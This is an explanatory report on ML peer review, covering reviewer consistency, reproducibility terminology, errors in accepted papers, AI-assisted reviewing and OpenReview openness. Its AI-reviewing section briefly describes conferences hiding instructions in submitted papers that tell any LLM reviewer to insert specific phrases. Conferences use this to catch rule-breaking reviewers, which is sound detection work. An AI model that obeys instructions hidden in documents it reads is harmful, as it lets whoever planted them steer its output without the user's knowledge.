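# Peer review, reproducibility and practical value in machine learning research

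## What peer review, reproduction and usefulness each mean in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Most of its research papers report experiments, which can be checked in several ways. In peer review, other researchers assess a submitted paper and advise a conference or journal whether to accept it. Reproduction means repeating the experiment. Practical value is the benefit people get from using a method in practice, minus the money and effort needed to adopt it. These checks examine different things, so a result can pass one and fail another.

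Peer review in machine learning happens mostly at conferences. The three best known are the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, call NeurIPS the premier international conference in the field. Machine-learning researchers usually treat the conference paper as the finished publication, whereas in many sciences a conference talk is a preview of a journal article. Reviewers assess the full text, and a decision comes within months, on a date known in advance, while a journal may take much longer. The machine-learning writer Denny Britz notes in *Replication Issues in AI research* that employers and funders judge researchers partly by where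 they publish.

### What a typical paper claims

Most empirical papers claim that method A beats baseline B on benchmark C. A baseline is an existing or simple method that researchers compare with the new one. A benchmark is a fixed dataset or task with a scoring rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, say a benchmark has four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard that ranks the scores. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, where the problem is to name the digit in each image. Current methods name about 99.87% of the digits correctly, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

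Suppose three researchers write a paper on Veinwise, a method they devised for identifying the disease on a tomato leaf from a photograph. Their benchmark contains 20,000 photographs that plant pathologists have labelled. The researchers train their model on 16,000 of them, using a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They hold back the other 4,000 as the test set, which they use only for scoring. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

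Before training, the researchers must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the model receives at each step. Training also involves random choices, such as the model's starting numbers and the order of the photographs. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and changing it usually changes the final score slightly.

The baseline identifies the disease correctly in 3,640 of the 4,000 test photographs (91.0%), and Veinwise does so in 3,700 (92.5%). The difference of 1.5 percentage points is the benchmark gain, which is the paper's only evidence.

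In symbols, let $f$ be a trained model, $x_i$ a test photograph, $y_i$ its correct label and $n$ the number of test photographs, and let $\ell$ equal 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The measured error is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

which comes to 9.0% for the baseline and 7.5% for Veinwise. Nobody cares about those 4,000 photographs in particular. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average over all the photographs that might have come from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step from one to the other: the model owes nothing to the test set, the test examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. (With 4,000 photographs, a score of 92.5% has a standard error of about 0.4 of a percentage point, so the third condition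 looks tolerable here.) The conditions license a conclusion about more photographs of the same kind. They say nothing about a different farm.

Authors and readers generally want more than that. Liao, Taori and colleagues observe in *Are We Learning Yet?* that researchers count a new method as a contribution if it improves on the relevant baselines, and that they assume the improvement will carry over to similar real-world problems. Often the benchmark exists only for research, and nobody outside research needs that exact problem solved.

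### Five properties of one result

The Veinwise result may have any of five properties: reviewers accepted it, a rerun reproduces it, a reimplementation reproduces it, it holds on new data, and it is worth using. A rerun repeats an experiment with the authors' code and data, while a reimplementation repeats it with new code written from the paper's description.

A paper can pass peer review even if rerunning its code does not reproduce its result. The reviewers of the Veinwise paper find it clearly written and its comparison sensible, so they recommend it. None of them has run anything, which is normal. Under its 2019 policy, as Pineau and colleagues describe it, NeurIPS asked for code only from accepted papers and did not expect reviewers to use it in judging whether the work was sound. After the conference, a student runs the Veinwise code and gets 91.1%, which does not match the paper's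 table because the authors had kept editing their script and released a different version from the one that produced the table.

Now suppose they had released the right version, so that anyone who runs it gets 92.5%. A second team ignores the code, builds Veinwise from the paper and reaches only 91.0%, no better than the baseline. The difference arises because the original code sharpens every photograph before training, a step the paper doesn't mention. With the same step added, the baseline also scores 92.5%. The paper's claim about Veinwise is therefore false, even though rerunning the code reproduces every number in the paper. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) report in *Position* that differences between a paper's description and its code are not uncommon, and Britz argues that only rebuilding a method from scratch reveals them.

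A more careful paper would have described the sharpening and applied it to both methods. Even if the gain survived that and the second team's own code scored 92.4%, the dataset would still be flawed. It contains several pictures of each plant, and a random split put pictures of the same plant in both the training and test sets. This favours Veinwise, which is good at recognising individual plants. This flaw is called leakage. Information reaches a model during training or selection that it would not have in real use, and this raises its score. The second team used the same 20,000 photographs, so its result has the same flaw. When a third team photographs tomatoes on other farms, Veinwise and the baseline both score 84%. Testing the same claim with new data or a different experimental set-up is called replication, and here it fails. The result does not generalise. Generalisation is how well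 a result holds on data, tasks or conditions other than those tested.

Finally, even if Veinwise had a clean dataset and gained 1.5 points on every farm where anyone tried it, growers might still have no reason to want it. Most of the additional correct answers might distinguish between two fungal diseases that need the same spray, while the model might need ten times the computation and no longer fit on a phone. It would then be less useful to growers than the model it improved on, even though the gain was real and general.

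These properties do not build on one another in a fixed order. A rejected paper can describe a method that thousands of people go on to use. A result can be reproduced by reimplementing the method, even when the original code is lost. Edward Raff, who spent years reimplementing other people's methods from their papers, reports in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) that his version outperformed the original more than once.

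### Why "reproducible" and "replicable" cause trouble

Researchers have names for some of these properties already. Unfortunately they do not agree on them.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the society was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match the rest of science. Since 15 May 2020, a result is "reproduced" if another team obtained it with the authors' artifacts (the code, data, trained models and instructions released with a paper) and "replicated" if the other team used its own artifacts. The ACM did not change badges issued before that date, so they use the words the other way round.

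In *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. They define replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. Raff studied what he calls independent reproducibility, which requires getting a paper's results without its authors' code. The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen surveyed well over a dozen definitions and does not distinguish reproducibility from replicability. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) defines reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusions by following whatever documentation the original team shared.

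| Source | "Reproducible" or "reproduced" | "Replicable" or "replicated" |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, badges up to 14 May 2020 | Another team, its own artifacts | Another team, the authors' artifacts |
| ACM, badges since 15 May 2020 | Another team, the authors' artifacts | Another team, its own artifacts |
| National Academies | Same data, code and conditions | Same question, new data |
| Pineau and colleagues | Same data, same analysis | Different data, same analysis |
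| Raff | Newly written code ("independently reproducible") | No separate meaning |
| Gundersen | Same conclusions from the shared documentation | Same as "reproducible" |

Sources disagree on what to call the second team's successful rebuilding of Veinwise, which used new code and the original photographs. The ACM would now call the result replicated, but in 2019 would have called it reproduced. Raff would call it independently reproduced, and Pineau and colleagues would call it robust. Under the National Academies' definitions it is neither reproduced, because the code is new, nor replicated, because the data are the original ones. Writers also sometimes use both terms for the same work. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, call their work a replication study and then count how many articles they reproduced.

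The rest of this report uses plainer terms with fixed meanings to avoid most of this confusion. A "rerun" uses the authors' code and data, a "reimplementation" uses newly written code, and a "replication" uses new data or a different set-up. "Reproduction" covers both reruns and reimplementations.

Researchers also need to decide how closely a result must match the original to count as reproduced. Gundersen separates three degrees. In the strictest, the outcome must be identical, so the rebuilt Veinwise must give the same answer for each of the 4,000 photographs. In a looser one, the answers may differ, but the same analysis, here a comparison of accuracy, must still put Veinwise ahead. In the loosest, even the analysis may change, provided the conclusion is the same. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Where a paper compared algorithms, at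 least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted figures within 10% of those printed. That last rule would be far too loose for Veinwise on its own, since it would accept a score of 83.3%, well below the baseline. Two studies with different rules can therefore report different rates of success for the same papers.

People also disagree about what a rerun is worth. Gundersen argues that running the same program on the same hardware means "only that someone else pushes a button" and has little if any value. In his view, something has to vary, even if only the computer and its software. He also argues that repeating an experiment raises trust in its conclusion, while only new and different experiments add evidence for the hypothesis behind it. The National Academies similarly note that an undetected error in the code will produce the same wrong answer every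 time. Pineau and colleagues reply that having the original code makes a result far easier to check. They are surely right; for example, somebody who can read the program can find the hidden sharpening step in Veinwise in minutes, but guessing it might take weeks.

### Two disputed claims

Some researchers hold that public reviews and shared code make accepted machine-learning papers trustworthy. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho makes the strongest case for shared code. He credits the field's rapid progress to three habits: researchers share data, share code that others can execute, and compete on common challenges with public leaderboards. Where all three are standard, a scientist can be running another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, and good ideas spread easily. Reviewing has also become more open, and few other sciences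 expose unpublished work to as much scrutiny. ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a public website where, as Pineau and colleagues explain, anyone could read the papers submitted for 2018 before the decisions and question their authors.

Critics answer that this scrutiny happens less often than it could. Britz wants code to be compulsory and treats its absence as a red flag, but says its presence is no evidence that a result is valid or general. Britz also suspects that hardly anyone except the authors reads most published code in detail. *Position* (2025), which calls for conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques, argues that they accept and even highlight flawed research and offer no formal way to correct it. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the proportion of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the large conferences they examined.

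Donoho's argument is about the speed of a whole field, and a field can move fast even when many of its papers are wrong, as long as people build on the ones that work. Shared code plainly makes a paper more trustworthy if "trustworthy" means only that a rerun will give the same numbers. It helps much less when a reader wants to know whether Veinwise will work on another farm.

The other claim is that even a reproducible benchmark gain may add nothing. Liao and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The comparison itself can be faulty, for example because the authors tuned their method carefully and the baseline hardly at all, which is a failure of internal validity. Or the comparison can be sound but the gain may not carry over to the broader task, which is a failure of external validity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites work finding that models frequently excel on benchmarks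 but underperform in practical applications. The growers who had no use for Veinwise show a third possibility, that the gain carries over but is not worth its cost.

There is a good case for benchmarks, and part of it is historical. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Seymour Papert and Marvin Minsky, two leaders of early artificial intelligence, asked a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. Promises on that scale went unmet for years, and the US defence research agency DARPA, which had paid for much of the work, had trouble telling whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it turned to concrete problems with public training data and scores on unseen examples, which let funders and rival researchers compare results. Some of the resulting gains have been very important. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel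 Prize for models that had far outperformed earlier methods on a long-running benchmark for predicting protein structure. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* sets out to explain both why benchmarks have worked and the crisis they now face.

Taken literally, the sceptical claim is hard to deny, because a few cases are enough to justify its "may". People disagree about how common such cases are, and about how much a benchmark gain should count before anyone has tried the method elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to argue about that case by case. They write the reasoning as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measured scores $M(F)$ of a set of models $F$, together with further assumptions $A$, support an inference $I$. Going from 92.5% on a test set to "Veinwise will help tomato growers" requires assumptions that the test set cannot settle, including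 that the growers' photographs resemble the benchmark's, that growers would act differently on the extra correct answers, and that they can afford to run the model.

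## What conference reviewers check and how far they agree

Conference reviewers are usually the first outsiders to assess the assumptions behind a benchmark gain, and they have to do so from the manuscript. They also have many papers to review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, when 17,886 reviewers shared the work.

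### From submission to decision

The four people who chaired NeurIPS in 2021 have described its reviewing in detail, and other large conferences work in much the same way. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, give these steps:

1. Authors uploaded their papers by 28 May, without their names, so that reviewers would not know whose work they were judging.
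2. Each paper went to an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers. The area chair recommended reviewers, and nearly every paper ended up with at least three.
3. Each reviewer read the paper, wrote a review, rated the paper from 1 ("trivial or wrong") to 10 (among the top 5% of accepted papers) and stated a confidence from 1 to 5.
4. On 3 August the authors saw the reviews. They had a week to reply.
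5. The reviewers and the area chair discussed the paper, and could go back to the authors with questions.
6. The area chair wrote a summary, called a meta-review, and recommended a decision. A senior area chair compared standards across several area chairs and helped the programme chairs, who run the whole process, to settle borderline papers.
7. Authors heard the outcome on 28 September. NeurIPS had accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions (25.6%).

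Reviewers are unpaid, and many have papers of their own under review. At NeurIPS 2021, the 67 days between the deadline and the first reviews included the time needed to assign the papers as well as read them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, say that as chairs of NeurIPS 2014 they gave most reviewers four papers and nobody more than five. At ICML 2026, the 17,310 reviewers on the main track wrote 90,822 reviews, about five each, and the whole process took three months.

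In 2014 NeurIPS asked reviewers to consider quality (whether the work is technically sound and its claims well supported), clarity, originality and significance. For its 2026 conference, ICLR asked reviewers, among other things, whether the paper supports its claims. It also told them that submissions are valuable when they "convincingly demonstrate new, relevant, and impactful knowledge". *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reproduces the ICLR instructions.

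Nobody expects reviewers to repeat the experiments. ICML told its 2026 reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but did not require them to read the appendices or supplementary material. Authors often put their code in the supplement, so a reviewer can follow the rules without opening the code. The NeurIPS confidence scale also suggests how much checking the organisers considered normal. A score of 3, "fairly confident", meant that the reviewer had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and only a 5 meant that they had.

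### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence tested how much the decision on a paper depended on which reviewers it got. They picked 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two groups and had both groups judge each paper independently. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the experiment again in 2021 with about 10% of submissions. They gave a copy of each chosen paper to a second area chair and a second set of reviewers. Neither committee knew the other existed. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under consideration.

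| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 38.7% | 35.1% |

Two committees that drew lots would also agree on many papers, simply because both reject most of what they see. Let $a$ be the share of papers that each committee accepts. The first accepts a paper and the second rejects it with probability $a(1-a)$. The reverse is equally likely, so the expected rate of disagreement is

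$$2a(1-a).$$

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees choosing independently at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less often. For 2014, the counts in the table give an acceptance rate of 26.2%, at which random committees would disagree on 38.7% of the papers. (Beygelzimer and colleagues use an acceptance rate of 25%, which gives 37.5%.) The real committees again disagreed about a third less often than random ones would.

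The better-known claim that half the accepted papers would change on a rerun expresses the same disagreement as a share of accepted papers. Each disputed paper is on exactly one of the two accepted lists, so if $d$ is the disagreement rate and $a$ is the acceptance rate, the other committee would reject a share $d/2a$ of a list. For 2021 that is 0.230/0.454, or about 51%. A lottery would have changed 77% of the list. The committees were more consistent on rejections, and a paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other.

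Much of this disagreement was mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a step, and counting these near misses as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16.0%. The organisers showed chairs the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers and got feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement, in 45% the chair stood by their own committee, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. But in some disputes only one committee had noticed close earlier work, a wrong proof or a flaw in the method. On 24 papers the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

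Being stricter would not have made the committees agree more. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers recommended for special presentation, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with 3 in common.

The 2014 sample is small, and Cortes and Lawrence think the share of accepted papers that would survive a second review could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. In 2021 some authors replied in detail only to the friendlier committee, which may have made the two committees disagree more. Despite these limits, the two results are close even though submissions grew more than fivefold in between, so they don't support the common complaint that growth has made NeurIPS reviewing more random.

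### Where the disagreement comes from, and what scores predict

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They modelled the score $y_{i,j}$ that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j},$$

where $f_i$ is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is what this reviewer thought of this paper in particular. They fitted the model to about 6,000 scores, and the variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, then, about half the variation in scores is personal opinion. In a simulation with that much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted a little over 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. More reviewers made the simulated lists more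 alike, with diminishing returns.

Careless reviewing probably doesn't fully explain why reviewers disagree, because co-authors, who know the work well, disagree too. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to rank their own submissions (*How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*). When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed on which was better about a third of the time.

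Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether papers with higher review scores had become more influential. Across the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and later citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had identified weak papers well but were poor at recognizing strong ones.

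That contrast may be somewhat overstated, because accepted papers occupy a narrow band of high scores, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Citations also measure attention, which a wrong result can attract as easily as a right one. Still, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written.

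### Why agreement would not show that a result replicates

If the two committees had agreed about every paper, that would have reassured authors, but it would not have shown that the results were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers based on their number of references, and so agree perfectly without learning anything about the science.

Real committees have a similar problem because both read the same manuscript, and the second gets no new data. Nothing in the Veinwise manuscript would reveal the hidden sharpening step or the leakage, so two committees would probably miss both flaws, and a third probably would too.

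Disagreement does, however, limit how much readers can infer from acceptance, because a decision depends partly on the paper and partly on chance. If two committees judge independently and equally well, and their decisions have correlation $\rho$, then acceptance cannot have a correlation above $\sqrt{\rho}$ with any fixed property of the paper. For NeurIPS 2021, $\rho$ is about 1 − 0.230/0.351, or 0.34, so the ceiling is about 0.59 (where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between acceptance and whether a result replicates is probably far lower, because it could reach the ceiling only if replicability were exactly what committees agreed about, and they are also instructed to consider novelty, clarity and importance.

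### Errors that reviewers miss

Few studies have directly tested whether conference reviewers spot errors, and reviewers have done poorly in them. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which sent papers to two committees instead of the usual one, provided some cases in which the flaws had not been inserted. The chairs rejected four papers over what they considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had wanted to accept them. On two more papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

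Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, searched for mistakes in papers that had already passed review. They built a checker with OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. The checker looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a faulty step in a proof or a number in the text that contradicts a table. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

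The researchers examined 316 of the checker's flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 errors in their own papers, and the checker found 60% of those. If both rates held across the whole sample, the 4.66 flags per paper would include about 3.9 real mistakes, out of about 6.5 present. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

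Most of the mistakes were minor, but many papers had at least one flagged mistake that might change a result or mislead a reader. The share was highest at TMLR (36.0%), followed by NeurIPS (30.8%) and ICLR (23.8%). One ICLR paper, for example, said a dataset had 30 million pairs of examples when it had about 0.3 million. The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Bianchi and colleagues still found an increase when they checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices do not fully explain the rise.

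Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist, which is a newer kind of error. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that one AI conference found hundreds of apparent examples in its papers. Anyone can detect such a citation by searching for the title, but a reviewer with five papers may not look up dozens of references in each.

Unlike these errors, which are visible on the page, mistakes in how an experiment was carried out often don't show in the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of research by AI systems, some of which contained hidden faults of method. Auditors who had only the manuscript judged 53.7% of cases correctly, when random guessing would score about 50% because the test set was balanced. With the files from the research process as well, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The papers were AI-generated and some of the faults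 were deliberate, so the exact numbers may not carry over to human work. But human reviewers face the same obstacle, because they cannot see a step that was left out of the manuscript.

### Reviewing with AI

Many reviewers now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. Pangram Labs, which makes a detector for AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full (cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, 2026). The estimate is uncertain because such detectors often label polished human writing as AI-written.

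In 2026, ICML ran a randomised trial of two rules on reviewers' use of LLMs. The strict rule banned LLMs entirely. The permissive rule let reviewers use one to understand a paper or polish their wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors were willing to have either rule and moved a random tenth of them to the strict one.

Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no difference in decisions between the two rules. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the strict rule and 26.5% under the permissive one, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. The trial also assigned some reviewers to a rule at random. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both randomly assigned groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 5.5 to 7% longer.

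Many reviewers broke the rules, however. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the strict rule said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule said they had used one in a way it forbade. Common reasons were a heavy workload and uncertainty about what was allowed. ICML also hid instructions in the papers that told any LLM to include two specific phrases in its review. The organisers caught 398 people who were reviewing as a condition of submitting papers, and rejected 497 of their papers. ICML detected violations in about 1% of all reviews, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). NeurIPS also used hidden prompts, and in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the AI researcher Sara Atito objects that reviewers are blamed too much for wider problems.

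The strict rule reduced AI use. Pangram's detector classed 48% of sampled reviews from the randomly assigned strict group as human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group. The trial is therefore good evidence that changing the rule makes little difference to decisions. It is weaker evidence about the effects of AI use itself, because both groups used AI heavily and nobody measured whether the reviews were correct. An earlier paper, *The AI review lottery* (2025), concluded that AI-assisted reviews raise scores and acceptance rates, and the ICML result does not rule that out for reviewers who have AI write the entire review.

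AI can also help reviewers improve their reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The revised versions were longer, and judges who did not know which reviews had received feedback found them more informative.

How well AI could catch the errors that people miss depends on the type of error. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used LLMs to insert 713 errors into papers from ICML 2025, each undermining a main claim. The best model they tested, GPT-5, located 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.5 caught 63.9% of a different set of 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers, with rates from 29% to 80% depending on the type of error. Two open models that their developers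 had tuned to review machine-learning papers caught fewer than 3%.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. For the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. The missing sharpening step in the Veinwise paper is also an omission.

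AI reviewers can also disagree widely. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had several models rate the same 150 papers. When the papers carried a statement that the authors had used no AI, the model Pro rated 99% of them at least a weak accept, while Haiku rated only 7% that highly. A conference that used one model for all its reviews would get more uniform decisions, but by choosing the model it would also be choosing how harsh the reviews were, perhaps without realizing it.

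Using AI reviewers might reduce the variety of criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, none of them a machine-learning venue. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and backed by evidence, compared with 48.2% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. But criticisms from pairs of AI reviewers overlapped far more than those from pairs of humans (21% against 3%), so AI reviewers that agree may also miss the same problems.

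### The case for review as selection

Defenders of conference review can accept most of this evidence and still argue that review was meant to select papers, not to certify their results. A conference has limited room and its audience has limited time, so somebody must choose the papers that look interesting and are clear enough to follow. On this view, reviewers shouldn't be expected to rerun experiments, just as a newspaper editor isn't expected to repeat a reporter's interviews.

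The instructions partly support them, since originality and significance are matters of judgement on which good researchers differ. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing the subjective element, because if committees make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones. A type of paper that every committee undervalued would never be accepted anywhere. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention reviewing for technical correctness alone as an alternative, as the journal *PLOS One* does, but say they still see value in the present process.

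Review also has some benefits apart from its verdicts. About half the authors Rastogi and colleagues surveyed said the reviews had changed how they saw their own paper. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, regard reviewing as a central way in which a scientific community forms, and point out that it helps scientists keep up with their field and teaches junior researchers how to evaluate work.

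This defence fairly describes what conferences can do, but not quite what they ask of reviewers. NeurIPS and ICLR have both told reviewers to consider whether a paper's claims are supported, so correctness is part of the job even if few reviewers have time to test it. Selection for interest is also noisier than the defence implies. A different committee would change half the accepted papers, and their scores did not predict citations. The defence applies best to weak papers, which committees mostly agreed to reject.

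Many readers treat acceptance as proof that a paper is good, and disagreement among reviewers is a reason not to. Cortes and Lawrence note that companies have begun to count publication at top conferences in performance reviews, and they advise against judging individual researchers by it. The same caution applies to a grower deciding whether to trust Veinwise. Acceptance at NeurIPS would mean that a few knowledgeable people judged from reading the paper that it was sound and interesting enough, though other reviewers might well have rejected it.

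## What public reviews and later corrections add

Acceptance is a yes-or-no decision, but readers can now often see the reasons behind it. ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML run their reviewing on OpenReview, and each publishes some of what reviewers and authors write there. Mistakes found after the conference are harder to look up because the conferences have no regular place to record them.

### What each conference publishes

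OpenReview, which dates from 2013, gives every submission a web page, and each conference chooses who can see each part. ICLR is the most open of the three. Under ICLR's rules for its 2027 conference, authors uploaded their papers by 16 September 2026, and the reviews went public on 29 October without the reviewers' names. For two weeks the authors could reply and upload revised versions, and anyone with an account could comment under their own name. The reviewers and area chairs then discussed the papers in private until 2 December, and decisions are due on 9 December.

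After that, ICLR names every submission's authors and leaves everything online, including rejected and withdrawn papers. ICLR (2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 of the 19,525 submissions to its 2026 conference. ICLR also warns authors that the record is permanent, and advises anyone who isn't certain that their paper is correct to keep working on it.

The other two conferences publish less. For accepted papers, NeurIPS (2026) releases the reviews, meta-review and discussion with the authors. If a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks to opt in. ICML first made its reviews public in 2025 and now also publishes the original submission of each accepted paper.

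| | ICLR | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of accepted papers | Public before the decision | Public after the decision | Public after the decision, since 2025 |
| Rejected papers and their reviews | Public | Public if the authors opt in | Opt-in in 2025; the 2026 instructions provide only for accepted papers |
| Comments from outsiders | During the discussion, signed | After the decision, signed | None during review, when papers are private |

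### What a reader can learn from a public review

If Veinwise had been submitted to ICLR, a reader could see whether its reviewers agreed and how close it came to rejection. One reviewer might have asked whether the baseline's photographs were prepared the same way as Veinwise's. The reader could then check whether the authors ran that comparison or only promised to. Comparing the first version with the final one would show which claims the authors had toned down.

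The public record is incomplete, though. Reviewers and area chairs deliberate partly in private, so the decisive argument may not appear in it. ICLR also doesn't require reviewers to open the code or to say whether they did. If nobody asked about the photographs, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers were satisfied or didn't think to ask.

Whether openness improves the reviews themselves is much less clear. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) predicted that public scrutiny would make reviewers fairer, but did not test this. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) used AI to grade 4,244 reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The ICLR reviews scored about 6.5% higher for correctness and 2.2% higher for completeness, but their criticisms were no better supported. These differences are small, and the two conferences also differ in their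 papers and reviewers. Both publish reviews, so the comparison can't show the effect of making secret reviews public.

There is even less evidence on whether open reviewing catches errors. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.49 mistakes per paper at ICLR, 4.68 at NeurIPS and 5.28 at TMLR. ICLR's slightly lower average may come from its sample, which went back to 2018, when papers had fewer flagged mistakes. TMLR, which also reviews openly, had the highest average.

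Comments from outsiders could bring in people who have tried a method, but fewer authors now seem to benefit from them. In a 2013 survey, about 60% of authors said such comments had helped them improve a paper. When Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 researchers in 2025, the figure was about 30%. Only 24% of respondents were comfortable commenting under their own names, and another 44% would comment only anonymously, which ICLR's 2027 rules don't allow. But about 75% said they sometimes found public reviews or comments on other people's papers useful. The survey went to people involved in ICLR 2025, so it probably under-represents researchers who avoid open reviewing.

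Only 27% of respondents wanted conferences to release all rejected manuscripts, and many feared that later reviewers would hold an earlier rejection against a paper. Reviewers also rely on OpenReview to keep their names secret, but in November 2025 someone exploited a bug to collect the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, and a commenter posted reviewers' names on 600 papers. ICLR found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. It gave every paper a new area chair and restored the reviews to their state before the discussion. This limited the tampering but also erased any changes reviewers had made after reading honest replies.

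### When an accepted paper turns out to be wrong

*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2022. It claims that dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller one meant to teach a model almost as well, also protects the privacy of the original data. The paper tests this with an attack that tries to guess whether a given image was in the training set. The attack's advantage is 2 × (success rate − 50%), so random guessing scores 0% and perfect success scores 100%. The advantage was 1.06% against condensation and 92.8% against a baseline trained on a random 1% of the images.

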